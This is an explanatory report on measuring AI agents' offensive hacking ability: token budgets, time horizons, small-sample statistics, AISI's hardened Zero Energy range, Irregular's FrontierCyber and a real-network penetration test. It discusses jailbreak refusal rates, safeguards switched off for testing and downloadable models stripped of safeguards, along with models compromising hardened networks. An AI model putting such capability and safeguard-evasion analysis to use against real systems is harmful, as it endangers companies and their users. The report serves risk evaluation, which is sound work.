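Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* raises an objection by asking why attackers don't already carry out twice as many attacks. It answers that some steps limit the rate, for example because suitable victims become harder to find. An AI advance would significantly increase the number of attacks if it helped with all of these steps, didn't help defenders just as much, and didn't provoke a strong reaction such as retaliation. Helping with only some of the steps may change little. The institute also notes that the DeepMind study leaves out skills such as money laundering, so even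 an agent that takes over a whole network may not have done everything a criminal needs.

*GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's safety report on the model of that name, makes a similar point about biological experiments. One unreliable step can hold down the success rate of a whole project, and OpenAI suspects that a major change will come only when the success rate per step passes a fairly high threshold. The arithmetic for a 32-step attack is consistent with this. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 19%, and raising it further to 98% brings that chance to 52%.

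OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning when it rated GPT-5.5 below Critical for hacking. It gave the model a lot of computing power to find and exploit flaws in widely used, hardened software, and the model produced no working attack of critical severity. A model that can't find a new flaw in such software can't complete an attack that requires one, however good it is at everything else. But this reasoning doesn't cover attacks that need no new flaw, such as the Equifax breach, in which the intruders used a published flaw and a file of passwords.

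Supporters of partial scores can reply that an attack can build on an earlier one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model using progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. RAND points out that an organisation that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may make it easier for a later agent to get started. A human attacker could also take over where an agent stopped.

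How much an unfinished attack is worth therefore depends on who is using the agent. A novice who can't do the missing step gains little, even if the agent has done everything else. A skilled attacker may find that step routine, and the agent could save them a day of scanning and trying passwords. The agent's score, say 22 steps out of 32, would be the same in both cases, and none of the scoring schemes above directly measures how much it helps each user. A direct test would have human testers of different skill levels continue from where a stalled agent stopped, and compare their times with those of testers who started from the beginning.

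Finishing a test range doesn't show whether a model will cause real harm either. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks but whose launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reply to the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence against milder ones, because attacks could become cheaper and more common without any single attack being catastrophic.

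Partial scores have a better record as an early warning, though a short one. No model completed the attack on The Last Ones until Mythos Preview did in April 2026, but the average number of steps completed had already reached 16 two months earlier, with Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2's partial score is now a similar warning about models that anyone can download. The model got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier, although AISI considers this weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks. The average doesn't show how many hard steps remain, so it is a poor guide to how soon models like GLM-5.2 will be able to finish the range.

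## How budgets, repeated tries and small samples change the result

No model finished The Last Ones until testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. This allowance, the token budget, is the amount of text a model may read and write in one run. AISI stopped two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 10 million. They would probably have failed with any budget, but the test couldn't have shown whether a larger one would have helped. With the same limit, Mythos Preview would presumably have finished no runs either, and would have seemed unable to take over a network.

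### Reading a curve of progress

McFadyen and colleagues studied how budgets affected the performance of up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks. Five benchmarks covered programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. The other two were AISI's own: a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, and The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. Each model attempted each task five times.

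The results appear as curves. For the puzzles, the curve's height at a given number of tokens is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. If 20 of 100 runs succeed within one million tokens and another 15 succeed before ten million, the curve is at 20% at one million and 35% at ten million. One set of long runs therefore also gives a score for every smaller budget.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that on AISI's puzzles, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which makes the curve roughly a straight line on a logarithmic token axis. Going from 25 to 50 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from one to two million, but costs 25 times as much. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber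 Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on AISI's ranges, where raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

A curve that goes flat has reached a plateau, meaning that more tokens no longer help. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the end of the curve as

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

where B is the largest budget tested and y is the score in per cent. They count the curve as flat if g is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, the last doubling has to add less than 0.3 points.

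On the puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, or 355 runs in total, one extra success adds only 0.28 percentage points to the score, and two successes in the second half of the budget are enough for a model to count as still improving. The result shows that the limit cut off some successes, but possibly not many.

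On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, a later version of Mythos Preview, were not. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had levelled off at a high score. These results fit poorly with AISI's expectation in May that performance on the range would keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

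A plateau can also come mainly from the harness rather than the model, if the harness limits the number of turns or handles the model's memory badly.

### Why newer models gain more

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to give agents long runs. Agents lost track of what they had found or couldn't recover from a failure, and a larger budget mostly led to more of the same mistakes. AISI and Irregular then found that models released around November 2025 could use 10 to 50 times the usual budget productively.

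McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of its five runs, then fitted a trend across models by release date. For puzzles of average difficulty, the trend implies that the share within reach was 49 percentage points higher for the newest model than for the oldest, released a year earlier. On tasks within reach, the newest model succeeded 22 percentage points more often and used about a quarter as many output tokens.

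Newer models have improved most on hard tasks, which tend to need the most tokens. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which hides some of the progress. Some progress is still visible, because newer models also start solving tasks earlier in a run.

For these reasons, McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish the whole curve and to compare models at the same budgets. The right-hand end of the curve shows what a well-funded attacker could do, and the left-hand end what someone with a few dollars could. But of 61 publications they checked for the seven benchmarks, 69% gave no token limit and 56% didn't state how many runs each task got.

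More computing doesn't always help, though. On a medical benchmark, raising the token budget from 16,000 to ten million added only 0.3 percentage points to the score. The models had no good way to check their answers and sometimes replaced a right answer with a worse one. A hacking agent gets quicker feedback because it can try a login and see whether it works.

The programming results don't fit this explanation as neatly, since a model can test its own code. On one benchmark, raising the limit from 16 to 30 million tokens also added just 0.3 points, but the usual budget was already so large that hardly any runs used all of it. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether their answers were right, nearly all the failed runs ended with the model resubmitting the same wrong answer.

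### The cyber time horizon

AISI also tracks progress with a single number, the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model would therefore succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble the short, self-contained tasks in AISI's set.

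The method comes from METR, a non-profit that measures AI systems' ability to write software. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, describes an early attempt to apply it to hacking. It assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability, β is the task's difficulty (based on the expert's time) and a sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. The 50% horizon is the task length at which β equals θ. At the 80% horizon, β is (ln 4)/a below θ, so a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

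Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, and that horizons were doubling about every five months. Each model tried each task only once, and most of the expert times were guesses made with an AI model's help. A small OpenAI model did slightly better than a larger one, which Peters attributes mainly to chance.

AISI had experts complete more than a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and about 5.9-fold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

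AISI gives several reasons to treat these figures with caution:

- Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and it has few measured human times for those.
- The trend rests on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them moves the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.
- The newest models had nearly run out of hard tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest every time, so the test can't put a reliable upper limit on its horizon.
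- The limit of 2.5 million tokens holds scores down. AISI keeps it because, without it, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon at all.

The token limit mattered a lot. In a later analysis, AISI compared time horizons at limits of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14. The trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger limit, so the 4.7-month doubling time partly reflects AISI's choice of limit. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because the longest task in the set, as AISI described it in May, took an expert only 12 hours.

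The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an independent estimate by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months. This estimate was also sensitive to the budget, with the 50% horizon rising from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget went from two to ten million tokens.

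None of these horizons measures the length of network attack that an agent can manage. The later version of Mythos Preview never failed at AISI's 8-to-12-hour puzzles with 2.5 million tokens, but it finished the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones in only six of ten runs with up to 40 times that budget.

### Trying again

An agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent run has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of succeeding at least once in k runs. At 30% per run, its chance of at least one success in five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Wiz Research and Irregular used this reasoning when they counted three of their websites as solved even though agents got the flag in only 30% to 60% of runs.

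The formula works for one target, but it can give a badly wrong answer when applied to an average over several. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time against half of its targets and never against the others. Its average is still 30%, but five tries at each target will get it into only about 49% of them. Wiz and Irregular's tenth website is like the targets that never fall, since no agent solved it in any run. Repeating the same attack doesn't help an agent that lacks information it needs.

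Tries also have to be long enough. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On two programming benchmarks, the ten short runs did better only when the total budget was close to the maximum, and then by 3 and 6 percentage points. They didn't repeat this with hacking tasks, but for The Last Ones, fewer and longer runs seem clearly better. An attacker with 100 million tokens could make three runs of 33 million, each of which might work, or ten runs of 10 million, none of which would have worked for any model AISI had tested.

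Whether a real attacker gets several tries depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between tasks that an attacker can restart from the same point and tasks where a failed try changes the situation. Someone who has copied a program or a file of scrambled passwords can work on it for as long as they like without being noticed. But a login page may lock the account after a few wrong passwords, and a website may block the attacker's address. Wei and colleagues assume that an attacker gets only one chance against targets like these.

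Wiz and Irregular are less strict. They think that four or five runs against a website are unlikely to set off an alarm. That is plausible for public websites, which receive a lot of suspicious traffic anyway, but less so for a monitored company network. If each failed run has a 50% chance of raising an alarm that ends the attack, an agent with a 30% success rate has only a 46% chance of succeeding within five tries, and further tries add almost nothing. Researchers who reset a range after every run therefore measure the best case for the attacker. But a criminal who doesn't care which company gets hit can treat each new victim as another try.

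### What a success costs

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. At about $2 a run, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time costs $6.67 per success, and one that succeeds 60% of the time costs $3.33.

Cost per success can also help in choosing a budget. Suppose every run uses its whole allowance, and that runs costing $1, $3 and $10 succeed 5%, 30% and 40% of the time. The cost per success is then $20, $10 and $25. It is high for very small budgets because many runs stop too early, and for very large ones because failing runs continue long after they have gone wrong. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their own difficult tasks. Long runs were still fairly cheap in early 2026. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average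 run on a puzzle and less than $60 for the most expensive.

The average cost per success can be much lower than the cost of the last few successes. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on Cybench with a spending limit for each try. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, a downloadable Chinese model, raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its success rate from 76% to 86% and its cost per solved challenge from $1.03 to $1.45. These figures imply that each additional solved challenge cost about $4.60.

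Refusals distort the measure further. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had three tries at each of 39 challenges and refused in 106 of the 117 tries. Kassianik and colleagues stopped a try as soon as the model refused, so its failures cost almost nothing. The other 11 tries all succeeded. The model therefore had a success rate of only 9% but the lowest cost per solved challenge in the comparison, $0.42. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused every time and scored zero.

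Cost per success also leaves out what an attacker pays to build the agent, adapt it to a target and employ people to run it. Wei and colleagues show that some of this can be very cheap. They used less than $36 of computing time, eight hours on one high-end chip, to improve an agent based on a small downloadable model, without outside help or a stronger model. Its success rate on beginners' puzzles rose by more than 40%, from 58% to above 80%.

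Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because the baseline is the success rate for a single try and the biggest improvements were on tasks where the agent could try repeatedly. The test also had only 36 puzzles, so a 40% gain means about eight more puzzles solved. Even so, a developer who tests a downloadable model once, in a standard harness, is likely to underestimate what people will get it to do.

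### How little ten runs can show

Most results on cyber ranges come from very few runs. Mythos Preview's first version finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, or 30%, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% or 50% could easily have had the same result.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes in ten runs, the usual 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times only about 2.5% of the time. This uncertainty also affects estimates for repeated tries. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 83%, but across the interval it ranges from about 29% to more than 99%.

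The later version of Mythos Preview finished six runs in ten, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%. This overlaps a lot with the first version's interval. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing each run, a gap of three or more runs would appear about a quarter of the time, so the increase from three to six is weak evidence on its own. The later version probably was better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, which the first had never done.

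Perfect scores and zeros also leave the true success rate uncertain. Suppose an agent succeeds in all 12 runs. If its true success rate is p, the chance of that is p¹², which falls to 5% when p is about 78%. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is at least 78%, but can't rule out that the agent fails one time in five. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten runs, could have had a true success rate as high as 26%.

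The curves for older models are based on even less data. AISI did 15 runs each of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million. A change in one of these curves just after 10 million could come from the smaller sample. An agent that finishes none of its five runs could plausibly have a true completion rate of up to 45%, although the number of steps it completed also gives some indication of how close it was.

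AISI acknowledges that its samples are too small to give precise success rates, though they are large enough to show that bigger budgets help. Measuring a 30% success rate to within ten percentage points either way would take about 80 runs. McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of about $80 per run for The Last Ones, so 80 runs would cost at most about $6,400 in model fees, which is not much for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

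## Networks with a planted way in and networks without one

Running an agent more times on a range gives a better estimate of how it does there, but doesn't show whether success means much when the range's builders left a way in on purpose. AISI describes its earlier ranges as networks whose weaknesses form "sequential attack chains". The US security company SpecterOps, in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, advertises networks with "known completion paths". Singer and colleagues used a program to check that an attacker could reach every asset in their 40 networks.

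### What a planted route gives away

If a network has a planted route, an agent is right to keep trying after a failed lead, because a solution exists. A real network may have no way in, or none that the attacker can find with the time and resources available. A planted route also requires only techniques that its builders knew. A model that has read enough about published attacks may therefore have already seen every technique it needs, and the test mostly measures whether it can find and combine them.

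The tests in Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* suggest that whether a flaw is planted matters a lot. In the easy test, a model looks for a planted flaw in a small part of a program, and in the difficult one, it looks for a zero-day in a large part. The Next Web reports that every model scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, while all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine flaw in a large library of production code. But the difficult test also gives the model more code to search, so the drop can't all be attributed to the planting.

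Researchers still have good reasons to plant routes. If an agent fails on a range with a known route, they know a better attacker would have got through. They can also use the steps of the route to score partial success. Without a known route, when an agent gets nowhere, it's hard to tell whether the agent is weak or the network is secure until some attacker gets in.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

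AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network with no intentionally planted route. AISI therefore risked building a network that was unbeatable. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range, which it named Zero Energy.

The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber security agency, helped review its security architecture. The designers also used threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance how someone might attack a system and planning defences to match.

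Like the practice network that Happe and Cito used, Zero Energy runs on Microsoft's Active Directory. The corporate, management and research parts of the company each have a separate installation, called a forest. An intruder who controls one forest doesn't automatically control another. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated computer, which keeps their passwords off ordinary machines. Machines sign or encrypt the messages they exchange, so an intruder can't easily forge or alter them. Protective software on the machines looks for malicious activity and can block it.

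Each agent started on an attacking computer with a standard set of tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. It received only an objective, which was to take over the research domain's Windows machines by recovering a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password.

The agents may still have assumed that a solution existed, because people rarely set tests that can't be passed. AISI ensured that the builders didn't know of a route, which is easier than stopping an agent from expecting one. The agent's expectation probably matters less than the builders' knowledge, though, because it can keep the agent going but gives it no information about where to look.

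### Twenty-three completed runs, all successful

AISI tested three OpenAI models, and two of them beat the range the first time anyone used it.

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short. The best run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9 points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

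AISI had expected the range to last, but its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote in a post that the models "blew through" the tests. Constantin (2026) reproduces the post in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The result on Zero Energy also depended on the token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If tokens cost about the same in every run, the $50 run used roughly 22 million. Under the 10-million-token limit AISI set for some older models on The Last Ones, GPT-6.2 Astra would probably have scored zero, and Zero Energy would have looked secure.

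For the same reason, the zero for GPT-5.6 Sol may understate what the model can do. AISI notes that the model, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. But the Astra runs showed that there was a way in, so the lack of one can't explain Sol's failure.

A perfect score in 12 runs is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the number of networks is a bigger limitation than the number of runs. All 23 successes came from one network, Zero Energy, so they are good evidence that the two models can beat it reliably but much weaker evidence about what share of other hardened networks they could beat.

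### What "original security research" means

AISI reports that both Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research" (quoted in CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). AISI had never seen models do this in its ranges.

The models treated the network as an open problem, forming hypotheses about how its services worked, designing experiments to test them and combining what they learned from different systems. When they lacked a working tool, they built one or repaired one they had. Zorz adds that the work drew on cryptography, the inner workings of operating systems and the analysis of protocols, the rules by which machines exchange messages.

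Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, broke into the Equifax copy by remembering a famous flaw. An agent doing research doesn't remember a flaw that fits. If a service rejects its request, it has to guess why, vary the request to test the guess, and work out whether what it learned is useful elsewhere. This may produce a new technique that isn't a zero-day, because the technique can misuse features that work as their maker intended.

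AISI may not have seen this behaviour before partly because models could finish its earlier ranges with known techniques and had little need to invent new ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network as the newer models and never got through, so the newer models probably have an ability that it lacked or had only in a weaker form.

### Does the result support a "Critical" rating?

OpenAI had rated both Astra models Critical for hacking before AISI published its findings. AISI says these findings support that rating under the criterion that covers devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

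The research behaviour is good evidence that the attack was new. The target was hardened by most ordinary standards, and certainly compared with The Last Ones, though AISI can't measure how much harder it was. The agents got no hints about the route. Their goal named a particular account in a particular domain, which is more specific than an instruction to steal the company's research, but the hard part was reaching that account.

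The evidence is weakest for "end-to-end", because a mistake in the range let the models skip part of the attack. AISI's conclusion is still a reasonable reading of the criterion, which doesn't require the attacker to start from the open internet or evade a security team.

### The head start

The mistake was in the settings of the range's router. It let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says the models in effect began with a foothold, although they still had no login details.

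The result therefore shows that the models could get from a connection inside a hardened network to control of its most sensitive part, but not that they could get inside in the first place. Happe and Cito's agent had started from a similar position and never gained control of a domain, even though that network's builders had filled it with weaknesses, so progress on the part of the attack that follows entry is large.

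Specialists built this network with care and reviewers checked the design, but it still had an opening that nobody intended. Real networks, which have no planted routes, have such openings too, and more people change their settings over more years than in this one.

Two other conditions made the range easier to break into than its design intended. AISI turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that stops intruders from stealing login details held in a machine's memory, because they didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. That may have made some of the middle steps easier. The systems also lacked security fixes released from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that installs fixes within days would have closed some flaws still open in Zero Energy, but plenty of companies are two months behind.

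### Safeguards and defenders

Because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, an ordinary customer would get much less hacking help from them than these results suggest. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), GPT-6.2 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. It launched Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists.

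Safeguards offer less protection once models that anyone can download have similar abilities, because users can remove the safeguards. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC expects this to happen during 2027 because downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months. When AISI reported on that gap earlier in the year, it warned that it couldn't predict from its findings whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps in ability. The NCSC's date is therefore a sensible assumption for planning, but little data supports it as a forecast.

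Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and respond, so the test can't show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do damage in a live network. The median attack took more than 15 hours, which would have given a team some time to notice.

### Conditions that cut both ways

The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up a recently published flaw or download a tool to exploit it, as a real attacker would. This probably made the attack harder. It also makes the research behaviour more convincing, since the models couldn't have copied a solution from a website during the run.

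The fictional company, Zero Energy, had a smaller network than most real companies, all of it on its own premises with no cloud services. It had none of the forgotten old machines that companies accumulate, and no real users who might click on a bad link or save a password in the wrong folder. An agent therefore had less to search but also fewer openings to find. It's hard to say whether this made the network easier or harder to break into than a real one, and the answer surely varies from company to company.

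The missing cloud services limit what the test covers, but there is some evidence that models can find unplanted routes in cloud systems too. In another project, AISI used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a cloud system. One model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data and workloads, using less than £150 of tokens. The attack chained five independent steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The attack started from a user's account, so, like the runs on Zero Energy, it is evidence about moving around inside a system, not about getting in.

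### Why AISI calls the result a floor

Despite these caveats, AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the test can't measure how much more a model could do once it succeeds on every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra might be only just good enough for Zero Energy, or it might be able to beat a much harder network, and it would score 100% either way. Only time and cost distinguish the two Astra models. A better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could also have improved the results, but AISI measured none of these.

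The phrase accurately describes ability under the test's conditions, but it is not a minimum success rate against real companies, where a security team or a properly configured router could lower the rate.

AISI plans to give the next version of the range two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold already in place. Suppose an agent succeeds in every run from the inside but in only two of ten from the outside. A company would then know that its protection came almost entirely from its outer defences, and that an attacker with a stolen employee laptop could get past them. If the agent did equally well from both, better outer defences of the same kind would hardly help. The single score from the first version can't distinguish these cases. AISI also intends to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, which will show whether only OpenAI's models have this ability.

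### Real products as targets

Irregular avoids planted routes differently, by using targets it didn't make. Its benchmark *FrontierCyber* has 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each has an objective that the testers can verify, such as running a command on a device, and no planted flaw. Depending on the challenge, the model may need to find a zero-day or exploit a known flaw in a realistic setup.

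GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the challenges (15%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). Irregular grouped the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to how well these models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The improvement is still clear in all three groups.

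GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days along the way, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. One was in a widely used database system and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server, which could provide a foothold in a real company. Another was in a common web browser, but Irregular had disabled the barrier that normally contains such an attack, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it. A third let a phone app with permission only to read text messages also change or delete them.

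These discoveries make it less likely that Booz Allen's result of zero reflects a general limit on AI, though the targets were different. Irregular still concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

### How both results can hold

GPT-6 Astra beat a hardened network in every completed run but failed at most of FrontierCyber, including everything in the top group. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the number of targets. Zero Energy is a single target, so a small improvement in a model can raise its score from 0% to 100%. FrontierCyber has 226 targets of varying difficulty, and the same improvement would let the model beat only some of them.

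"Hardened" also means different things in the two tests. A hardened network is a collection of carefully configured products, and an attacker can exploit the way they fit together. Zero Energy had three forests and many services, and one workable path through them was enough. A hardened product, such as an up-to-date browser with all its barriers in place, offers fewer combinations to try, and its maker may have spent years removing flaws. An agent could be very good at finding gaps between products and still fail to break into the best individual products.

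Zero Energy's easier conditions probably explain some of the difference too. FrontierCyber uses current software, while AISI's systems lacked recent fixes and some of their usual protections.

Neither test measures the share of real company networks that such a model could take over. The NCSC offers a rough judgement in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. As KBY Technologies quotes it, the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, especially those that don't meet the government's recognised security standards. It warns against taking Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and expects defenders could detect such attacks.

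## Real networks and active defenders

Cyber ranges have no everyday users and usually no defenders. MHBench had no defenders, and Zero Energy had only automated protection. A test on a network that people use every day is much harder to arrange, because a careless scan can knock out a service and a successful attack can expose private data. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) arranged one at a large research university, described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*.

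### Ten professionals and a university network

The target was the university's computer science networks, about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. Seven were open to the internet, and the other five required a private connection. The university scanned for weaknesses every month, set deadlines for fixing them and ran firewalls on individual machines.

Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. Each had a student-level account, a computer to attack from and instructions to report any weaknesses they found. The AI agents used the same kind of computer.

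The researchers tested six existing combinations of harness and model, and their own new harness, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and notes, and starts sub-agents to work on particular targets, with instructions written for each job. At its peak, it had eight sub-agents working at once. Another module tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. Like AISI's harness, ARTEMIS summarises earlier work so it can run for hours.

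One version of ARTEMIS used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other used several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted, to match the professionals' time.

### How the scoring worked

Each weakness earned points for severity and for technical complexity. The severity points, W, ran from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical weakness. Complexity had two parts, D for how hard the weakness was to find and E for how hard it was to exploit:

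- D + E + W if the tester exploited the weakness
- D − 0.2E + W if the tester only confirmed that it was there.

If a critical weakness rates 4 for difficulty of finding and 5 for difficulty of exploiting, a tester who exploits it gets 17 points and one who only confirms it gets 11. Oddly, the penalty makes confirming a hard-to-exploit weakness worth less than confirming an equally well-hidden one that is easy to exploit.

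The table shows the three best professionals, the lowest-scoring one, and every agent that found anything.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Severity | Complexity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
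| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest professional | 3 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, but it led the next professional by only 5.2 points, less than the severity points for one critical weakness. The scoring formula also doesn't deduct points for false reports, which helped ARTEMIS more than the professionals.

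It was still a strong result for models from 2025. At least three of the nine findings must have been critical for the total to reach 54 severity points, so the agent didn't earn its score from trivial findings alone.

The other agents did much worse. Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, beat two of the professionals, and CyAgent beat none. Both agents mostly reported things a scan would find, and both stopped early, Codex after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours. Two other harnesses, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals.

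Incalmo, the toolkit that had reached a target in 37 of 40 simulated networks, found nothing on this network. Its very high score in simulation was therefore almost useless for predicting how it would do here. Lin and colleagues say that it stalled while exploring the network because its sequence of tasks was too rigid. The size of the network may also have contributed, since Singer and colleagues designed the toolkit for a few hundred machines.

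The harness made a large difference in this network. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent 19.4. But on Cybench's puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attributed to chance. ARTEMIS keeps an agent organised over many hours and many targets, which is less useful for solving a single puzzle.

### Costs, false alarms and missed weaknesses

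Lin and colleagues report that ARTEMIS can cost $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and beat only half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour ($944 over 16 hours), about what an average US penetration tester earns.

The agents appear to cost less per valid finding than the professionals. Assuming ARTEMIS's spending was even over time, the second-placed version cost about $66 in model fees per valid finding in the first ten hours, and the GPT-5 version about $30. The professionals' fees come to about $290 per valid finding. But the agents needed a member of the research team to watch them the whole time, and the model fees don't include that person's pay.

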